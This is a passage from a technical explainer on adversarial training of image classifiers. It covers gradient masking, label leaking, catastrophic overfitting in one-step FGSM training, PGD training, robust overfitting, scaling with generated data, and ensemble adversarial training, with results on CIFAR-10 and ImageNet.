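Tramèr and colleagues found that noise computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 did less damage to undefended networks than noise computed on the ordinary Inception v3. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 had an error of 19.6% on clean images, 38.0% with the ordinary network's noise and 30.8% with the adversarially trained network's noise, so the latter did only about 60% as much additional damage. For an undefended Inception v4, the errors with the two kinds of noise were 39.2% and 31.1%. The simpler explanation, that the adversarially trained network had memorised what its own noise looks like, would not by itself explain these differences, because the undefended networks never trained on that noise.

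This comparison isn't conclusive by itself, because adversarial training may change which features a network relies on, and noise aimed at different features would also transfer less well. But the one-step attack was also much weaker than a multi-step attack on the network it was computed for. Together, the two results suggest that training had weakened the attack itself, in addition to any familiarity the network had gained with the attack's patterns.

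Researchers call this state gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes networks whose gradients become misleading through training, as this one's did, from defences that break the gradient by design, for example by adding a step that has no derivative. Seven of the nine defences it examined from one machine learning conference broke the gradient by design, and stronger attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

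They list several warning signs: attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access, one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random search finds errors that gradient search missed, or allowing larger perturbations doesn't help the attacker. The signs do not catch every case. The Inception v3 network shows the first sign but not the second, since multi-step attacks still beat one-step attacks on it.

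### When attacked images are easier than clean ones

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that another Inception v3, trained on FGSM itself, correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of 8 brightness levels, even though the attack is meant to make images harder to classify. Accuracy on FGSM images also rose as they increased the budget from 2 levels to 8, which is another warning sign.

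This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the direction in which it moves the pixels carries information about the label. Because the transformation is simple and predictable, a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. The rippled cat classifier does this automatically, because FGSM adds 5 to the score of any picture labelled "cat". A cat that was misclassified with a clean score of −3 therefore scores +2 after the attack and is classified correctly.

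The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely label instead of the correct one. A network trained and tested that way scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. They therefore recommended training and testing with one-step attacks that do not use the correct label. This fixes the implausible scores but not the underlying problem of misleading gradients, which Tramèr and colleagues found in a network trained this way.

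Label leaking may occur even when the attack does not use the true labels. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports such leaking and describes it as a natural result of adversarial training. According to its analysis, a step in the FGSM direction can lower the loss of a network trained on one-step attacks, as happens in the rippled classifier.

Label leaking is easy to miss on simple data. When Kurakin and colleagues went back to the FGSM-trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. The network made so many other errors on FGSM examples that its accuracy on them stayed below its clean accuracy for most perturbation budgets.

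### A collapse within one pass through the data

In smaller experiments, researchers saw a network move to the degenerate solution. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, the network's accuracy against PGD attacks suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. For about 23 passes through the data (epochs), PGD never caused more than 1.05 times the loss that FGSM did, so the single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who watched only the FGSM score would have thought that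 the network had become much more robust.

They also tracked how straight the loss surface was, using a measure called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random perturbation from within the budget. The measure is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere in the box, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. It is near 0 if the gradient at the image is unrelated to the gradient elsewhere in the box. The measure dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

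Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters, each of which scans the image for one small pattern. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Even a tiny random change to the image switched on many of the network's units, which changed the gradient. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not identify particular filters that caused the collapse.

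This experiment also explains why FGSM training works at first. The random initial weights give a fairly straight loss surface, with an alignment of 0.85 in the ResNet-18. The network learns the distortion only after some training.

### Starting from a random point

Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their random-step attack. It correctly classified more than 90% of the examples from that attack, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues changed the attack in two ways. They started from a random point anywhere in the box, instead of moving every pixel up or down by exactly half the budget, and they took a full-sized gradient step before clipping the result to the budget. Over ten MNIST runs, average robust accuracy was 86.2% with their method and 34.6% with the earlier one. The standard deviation across runs was less than one point with their method and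 36 points with the earlier one.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, networks gained some robustness only with the random start. The table gives Wong and colleagues' results for networks trained with the same speedup techniques.

| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped just before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
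| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Stopping early is a simple remedy, since a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse. But it ends training before the network has learned to classify clean images well. A random start avoids this problem and gets within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time, but it fails completely if the step is large enough to push every pixel to the edge of the budget.

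Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM from the clean image changes each pixel by the full budget, up or down, unless the gradient is zero, so the network might learn to resist only those values. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations of a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the allowed range than those of a robust one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but pushing every finished perturbation out to a corner of the box. The network trained only on full-budget changes, yet it reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.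 For a budget of 8/255, the average length is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, close to the 45.6% reached with the random start, with early stopping in both cases.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that random starts help a network recover from a collapse. In one experiment, training used FGSM without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network repeatedly overfitted and recovered, and it ended up robust. Training with random starts but no PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that random starts only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

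Random starts also stop working at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, they worked up to 9/255 but left the network with 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found that random starts failed at 8/255, although Wong and colleagues had succeeded at that budget with the same type of network. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 therefore seems close to the method's limit, where small differences in training can decide whether it works.

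### Straightening the loss surface

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, makes distortion costly. It adds a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant times

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big)$$

The GradAlign penalty is zero when the gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point have the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. With it, FGSM training did not collapse at any tested budget, up to 32/255, or over 200 epochs. Training is about three times as slow as plain FGSM training because it has to compute how the gradients change with the weights. This extra work cancels almost half of the computation that FGSM saves compared with ten-step PGD.

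de Jorge and colleagues avoided this cost by adding more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, first changes each pixel by a random amount of up to twice the budget, then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \qquad x_{\text{N-FGSM}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_{\text{aug}}), y)\big)$$

N-FGSM does not clip the perturbed image back to the budget around the clean image. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the random start has raised a pixel by 6, and the gradient step adds 8. Clipping would keep only 2 of those 8 levels, removing most of the adversarial part of the perturbation. Without clipping, the network trains on the full step, and a pixel can move by up to 24 levels. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's accuracy under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, using about a third of the training compute.

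This result counts against the idea that random starts work mainly by shortening perturbations. N-FGSM's perturbations are longer on average than those of Wong and colleagues' method, yet they prevent the collapse at budgets where the shorter ones do not. When de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss surface after training, it was smooth with N-FGSM and GradAlign but distorted with the two older methods. Training with strong noise apparently discourages fine ripples in this surface, because they would make the network's output change erratically between noisy copies of the same input. That would explain why noise helps even when it lengthens the perturbation, but not why plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step also worked.

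### Networks that are already robust

The collapse is much less of a problem when training starts from a robust network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took two image-classifying transformers (Swin and ViT) that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet and adapted them to five smaller image collections. They used FGSM with no random start or penalty. On the Swin network, robust accuracy averaged 0.39 points below that of seven-step PGD at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points below it at 8/255. Fine-tuning took about a quarter as long as with PGD. GradAlign did not improve average robust accuracy on the collection where they tested it, and it made fine-tuning 51% slower.

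Zhao and Bagchi also tested these networks on two of the collections with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Networks fine-tuned with FGSM scored on average within half a point of those fine-tuned with PGD, so misleading gradients do not explain the networks' robustness.

The fewer weights they adjusted, the more stable training was. When they updated the whole network, it began to overfit at a budget of 12/255, and by 16/255 its best robust accuracy was 10 points below that of PGD. When they trained only the final layer, training did not collapse even at 32/255. They suggest that limiting how far the features can change keeps the network from reaching the degenerate solution. By contrast, a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch with FGSM ended with almost no resistance to PGD at 8/255. At moderate budgets, one-step noise thus seems able to preserve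 a network's existing robustness, even where it can't reliably create it.

### Masking without adversarial noise

A network can also develop misleading gradients without being trained on adversarial examples. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network picks a label, half the time from its predicted probabilities and half the time completely at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. Training then makes rewarded labels more likely. This takes about 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for conventional training.

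On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way classified 56% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 5% for a conventionally trained one. The large perturbation budget is a reason to doubt that result. Perturbations could have an overall length of up to 7.0, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 32 brightness levels, which is four times the usual cap. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, even PGD training reached only about 50% at the usual cap.

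Zou and colleagues found that the attack made little progress on the reward-trained network. Successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions on the conventional network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly cancelled each other, and the gradients were also much smaller. When they computed the perturbations on the conventional network and transferred them, the reward-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.29%. A more adaptive version of PGD also nearly eliminated its advantage, reducing its accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 15.4% for the conventional network.

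Adding adversarial training, with FGSM noise of up to 3/255, raised the reward-trained network's accuracy on the transferred examples to 30.88%. A conventionally trained network reached only 9.53% with the same adversarial training, so the improvement came from combining the two methods. Zou and colleagues argue that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the images, while reward training makes the gradients harder to exploit. However, the effect on gradients still inflates white-box test results. The network trained with both methods scored 48.6% under PGD on its own gradients but only 22.6% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained conventional network.

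## What does training on a network's own multi-step attacks achieve?

A network can't defeat PGD just by distorting the slope at the original image. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on its own seven-step PGD perturbations, with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after they used its weights to perturb the images with 20 steps of PGD. Against the same 20-step attack, the same architecture scored 0.0% after FGSM training and 3.5% after ordinary training.

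### Does PGD find the worst perturbation?

A score of 45.8% under PGD would overstate the network's robustness if another attack could find much worse perturbations in the same box. Mądry and colleagues looked for such perturbations by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the box and roughly at right angles to one another. Their losses were almost identical, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

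They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand every such attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with limited computing power. They also conceded that there might be isolated perturbations with a much higher loss that even 100,000 starts would miss.

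Runs of the attack that reach similar losses can still fool the network on different images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a single run of 100 steps reduced the trained network's accuracy to 91.8%, and taking the best of 20 such runs for each image reduced it to 89.3%.

Later tests mostly support the conjecture. The usual test is now AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. Misleading gradients are therefore unlikely to inflate a score, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts AutoAttack scores only about one point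 below those from a 40-step PGD attack. For the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), Square and the smallest-perturbation search found nothing that the two versions of PGD had missed.

### What Danskin's theorem does and doesn't guarantee

A weight update should lower the worst-case loss, which for one image is

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

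Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the update, gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction *h*:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here S\*(θ) is the set of perturbations that tie for the highest loss. If there is only one, a small step against the gradient at that perturbation lowers φ. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at *any* of the tied perturbations gives a direction that lowers φ.

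*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) disproved that corollary with a counterexample in which such a step, however small, raises the worst-case loss.

A case with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0, where two perturbations each give a loss of 1. Near this point, the first perturbation's loss is 1 + 2*a* + *b* and the second's is 1 − 2*a* + *b*. A gradient descent step on the first loss, with step size 0.01, moves *a* to −0.02 and *b* to −0.01. The first loss falls to 0.95, but the second rises to 1.03, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering *b* alone by 0.01 would have reduced both losses to 0.99.

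Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but the 100,000 restarts produced many separate perturbations with nearly equal losses, and a step of ordinary size can cause the same trouble at a near-tie. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that chooses better directions, and on CIFAR-10 it made robustness rise faster early in training. But standard PGD training still gave better results on networks built from the usual components, and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory can't explain why. The case for using the gradient at PGD's perturbation is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

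### Protection against noise from other networks

Mądry and colleagues also trained copies of their wide CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights, computed perturbations on each copy, and applied them to the others. The table shows accuracy under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Target trained on | Clean images | Own perturbations | From a normally trained copy | From an FGSM-trained copy | From a PGD-trained copy |
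|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| Own FGSM noise | 90.3% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Own PGD noise | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

The PGD-trained network had never trained on perturbations from another network, yet noise from a normally trained copy lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points. One would expect this, since the min-max objective covers every perturbation in the box. But Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD reliably fools networks trained on noise from similar networks.

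The most damaging transferred noise came from the other PGD-trained copy, which reduced accuracy to 64.2%. An attacker without the weights therefore does the most damage by training a robust source network too, but still does less than an attacker with the weights. This suggests that the gradients of the PGD-trained network are not misleading. The order was slightly reversed for the normally trained network. Transferred noise fooled it on every image, while its own noise failed on 4.1% of them, so the white-box attack on it was slightly too weak.

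### Network size, clean accuracy and computing time

A robust classifier has to give the same label to every point in a box around each image. A simple boundary may separate the images but still cut through many of the boxes, so robustness needs a more complicated boundary and a network large enough to represent it.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and doubling its size repeatedly. Small networks learned to classify clean digits well under ordinary training, but under PGD training they output the same digit for every image. A network too small to separate the boxes can minimize its loss by ignoring the image. If it gives all ten digits equal probability, its loss is 2.3 whatever the noise, while a network that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

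On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider helped PGD-trained networks mostly on clean images, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

After PGD training, the larger MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below some brightness threshold, so noise has no effect on pixels darker than the threshold by more than the budget. Mądry and colleagues tried to build similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

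Even the wide CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy, falling from 95.2% to 87.3%, which is a typical loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with published results for the same architectures under ordinary training. The average loss was 7.9 points over 41 CIFAR-10 networks, 8.5 points over 30 ImageNet networks, and 14.0 points over ten CIFAR-100 networks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, each with a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 category.

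Training also takes far longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten-step PGD makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. This is slightly less than a simple count of gradients would suggest, presumably because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. The extra computation is a particular problem with large photographs, so Wang and colleagues reduced the attack from ten steps to three for their ImageNet experiments.

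One-step training, when it doesn't collapse, now comes close to multi-step training on small networks. The best one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

### Robust overfitting

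Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a network can become less robust on test images if PGD training continues too long. Ordinary image classifiers usually improve with longer training, or at least don't get worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, cutting the size of the weight updates to a tenth after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

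| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell as well, by more than 13 points, though results varied a lot from epoch to epoch.

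Developers can detect the collapse of one-step training by running PGD on training images, but they can't detect robust overfitting that way. The network withstands PGD on those images, but part of that resistance doesn't carry over to new ones, so developers have to test on held-out images to find the problem.

The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the network from the best epoch. For a ResNet-18, the network's robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they chose the epoch using the test images.

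Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, a popular method that trains on a weighted mix of clean and robust losses. Both results used the same architecture and the same attack. People had taken the TRADES result as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

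Three standard remedies for overfitting, penalising large weights, cutting random patches out of the images and blending pairs of images, all reduced the decline in robustness, but none worked better on its own than early stopping. Making the network larger neither caused the decline nor prevented it. Wider networks were more robust at their best epoch, but their robustness still declined afterwards.

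Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to the min-max formulation of the training objective and propose giving the attacker and the network different objectives. Experiments by Rice and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data also contributes, because the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was more images.

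### More images and larger networks

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set and used an ordinary classifier to label them. The best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Robust accuracy still varied widely from epoch to epoch, so they had to choose when to stop training.

Other groups got similar gains. A 2019 network whose developers also used unlabelled photographs scores 59.53% under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. New training techniques have improved networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone by much less. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that a WideResNet-34-10 with an add-on defence published in 2026 still scores just under 50%.

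Researchers then turned to image generators, which can supply new CIFAR-10-style pictures without limit. By 2023, training sets with up to 50 million generated images had helped raise the AutoAttack record to about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how much further this could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and fitted the resulting robust losses with a formula of this form:

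$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and *E* is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. Less realistic images raise both *B* and *E*, so a better generator lowers the loss even when the number of images stays the same.

With good generated images, the fit implies that network and dataset should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times as much computation is best spent on roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images. Earlier record-holders were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training computation as a previous record-holder, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%, to train a network with 79 million weights that scored 71.59%. Another of their networks, trained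 only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The largest network was trained on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, so more data and a larger network raised both. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 pixels wide.

### The records in 2026

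The highest listed score on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). They started from a network that scored 73.71% and modified it without changing its weights. For each channel (the output of one filter), they computed the mean and standard deviation over the training images. They then inserted a step that replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. This removes small fluctuations and keeps large ones. The same step raised the best ImageNet score from 59.56% to 62.12%, at a budget of 4/255.

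The inserted step has a gradient of zero for the values it blocks, so part of the gain could come from gradient masking, though AutoAttack's gradient-free search reduces that risk. Either way, adversarial training accounts for nearly all of both records, and the inserted step adds only 1.6 and 2.6 points.

Both scores were still the highest in the copy of the RobustBench leaderboard that Bunzel analysed in July 2026. That copy contained no network published after 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted. Progress on ImageNet had been quick until then. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest transformer reached 47.60% only after its developers switched from one attack step to two. The ten most robust ImageNet networks still average 77.9% on clean images, while the best ordinary network scores 91.0%.

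A single score also depends on the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the budget grows and found that the curves of different networks cross. When they changed the per-pixel budget on ImageNet, all ten networks they compared moved by at least two places in the ranking. They also assembled their own sets of attacks, which matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 networks under a per-pixel budget. AutoAttack scores are therefore upper limits on a network's true robust accuracy, though apparently fairly close to it.

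Scale alone is unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their largest network needed.

The ceiling may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the largest network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable, and in 39% of those cases most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. At 8/255, noise aimed at a robust network sometimes changes what a person sees, which the budget is supposed to prevent. If people labelled the rest of the test set correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close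 to the predicted ceiling. Three raters from one team are a small sample. Invalid images also explain only part of the network's errors. Without them, its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

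## What does training on noise from other networks achieve?

PGD training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and often lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Training on noise from other networks takes less computation, because developers can compute the noise before training starts. The network in training also can't weaken this noise by distorting its own gradients. But this noise is designed to exploit the weaknesses of the networks it came from, so a network may learn to withstand it and still be vulnerable to noise computed against itself.

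### Mixing a network's own noise with noise from others

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to prevent gradient masking, in which one-step training makes the gradients misleading instead of making the network robust. Their method takes part of the noise from pretrained networks whose weights never change. On ImageNet, training runs like this:

1. Choose two or three source networks that have already had ordinary training, for instance an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2.
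2. For each batch, pick at random either the network in training or one of the sources.
3. Compute one-step noise on the chosen network for half the images in the batch, stepping towards the label it considers least likely.
4. Update the weights of the network in training, using the correct labels for all the images.

With two source networks, about a third of the batches contain the network's own noise. If the developer has stored the sources' gradients in advance, only these batches need a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues didn't store them, and had to use batches of only 16 images to fit all the networks in memory. An Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 when trained only on its own noise. They attribute the slower progress to the small batches and the harder examples.

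### A guarantee with a condition

Their theorem treats a future attack as a new source of data. If the network withstands the attacks from its static sources, its error on a new attack is bounded, provided that the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training. The formal version assumes, for simplicity, that all the training noise comes from the static sources. With high probability,

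$$R(h, \mathcal{A}^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \text{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N + \text{a term that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}$$

The left side is the expected loss of the network *h* under the new attack 𝒜\*. The first term on the right is its average loss on *N* training examples, and R_N measures how flexible this type of network is. R_N goes to zero as *N* grows, so with enough data only the discrepancy, disc, separates the training loss from the loss under the new attack.

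The discrepancy for one training attack is based on how often two networks of the given type give the same answer under that attack and how often they do under the new one. It is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of such networks. The overall discrepancy is the average over the training attacks. If two networks agree on 90% of images under the only training attack and on 40% under the new one, the discrepancy is at least 0.5.

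For deep networks, the bound is probably too loose to be useful, because a class of networks this flexible almost certainly includes some pair with a large difference. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger formal guarantees were unattainable on ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

### Results on ImageNet

They tested the networks with noise from an Inception v4 and two ResNets that were not used in training. Five attack methods, applied to each of these three networks and to all three together, gave 20 transferred attacks. The table shows error rates with a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the highest error rate under any single attack.

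| Network | Training noise | Clean images | Own one-step noise | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Own and two sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Own and three sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Own | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
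| Inception ResNet v2 | Own and two sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For the Inception ResNet v2, adding two source networks to the training lowered the worst error across the 20 attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, which is less than seven percentage points above the network's error on clean images. An attacker who could try several of these attacks on each image would cause a somewhat higher error.

Noise from other networks could help because it is more varied or because it doesn't depend on the weights being trained. Comparing the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks helps to separate these explanations. Adding noise from a third other network lowered the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points. It also reduced the share of the network's own noise from a third to a quarter, and the error on that noise rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that variety helps a little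 and that the main benefit comes from using noise that doesn't depend on the network being trained. Their MNIST results are consistent with this. For one design, noise from a single other network of the same design lowered the worst transferred error from 10.8% to 6.6%, and noise from three networks lowered it to 6.5%.

Training with other networks' noise also made the gradients less misleading. On the Inception ResNet v2 trained only on its own noise, a one-step attack achieved 8% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. Adding noise from two other networks raised this to 14%, close to the 17% for an undefended network.

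Ensemble training did not remove the harmful perturbations, however. An attacker with the weights could fool the ensemble-trained networks with multi-step attacks, or with a random step followed by a gradient step, about as often as they could fool networks trained only on their own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues argued that these perturbations would help attackers without the weights only if they transferred reliably between networks. In their tests they did not, and the strongest of the 20 attacks were FGSM attacks.

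Their Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine learning conference. On an easy set of images, it scored 95.3% under attack, compared with 97.9% on the unaltered images. They then published the weights, so later entrants could attack the network directly. The defence that won the final also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy added random changes to each image before passing it to the published network, and it scored at least 53.6% against every attack.

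### When the attacks became stronger

Transferred attacks have improved a great deal since 2017. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred of them under common conditions, with a ResNet-50 as the usual source and a budget of 16/255. FGSM noise fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 32.8% of images and plain multi-step noise on 17.7%, which agrees with the earlier finding that multi-step noise transferred poorly. GRA, a newer multi-step attack, fooled it on 81.9%. Many newer attacks stabilize the search by carrying over gradients from earlier steps or averaging gradients from nearby points.

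The published ensemble-trained networks are now standard targets for these attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) computed noise on an Inception v3 and an Inception v4 together. The noise fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on 89.5% and 90.0% of images and the Inception ResNet v2 on 82.5%. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports success rates of 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% on three ensemble-trained networks, with noise computed only on an Inception v3.

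All three published networks had trained on one-step noise from an Inception v3, but this didn't protect them against noise from a better attack on the same kind of network. The test images may differ from those used in 2017, but that can hardly explain why the Inception ResNet v2's worst error rose from 27.0% to more than 80%. The new attacks are much stronger than the ones used in training, so the theorem's condition no longer holds.

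Other defences performed very differently in the 2026 benchmark. HGD, the denoising method that won the 2017 competition, failed on 8.8% of images under the older FGSM attack and 73.6% under the newer GRA. An adversarially trained network did worse than HGD against FGSM, failing on 40.0% of images, but its failure rate rose only to 49.7% under GRA.

### Noise from a network that is already defended

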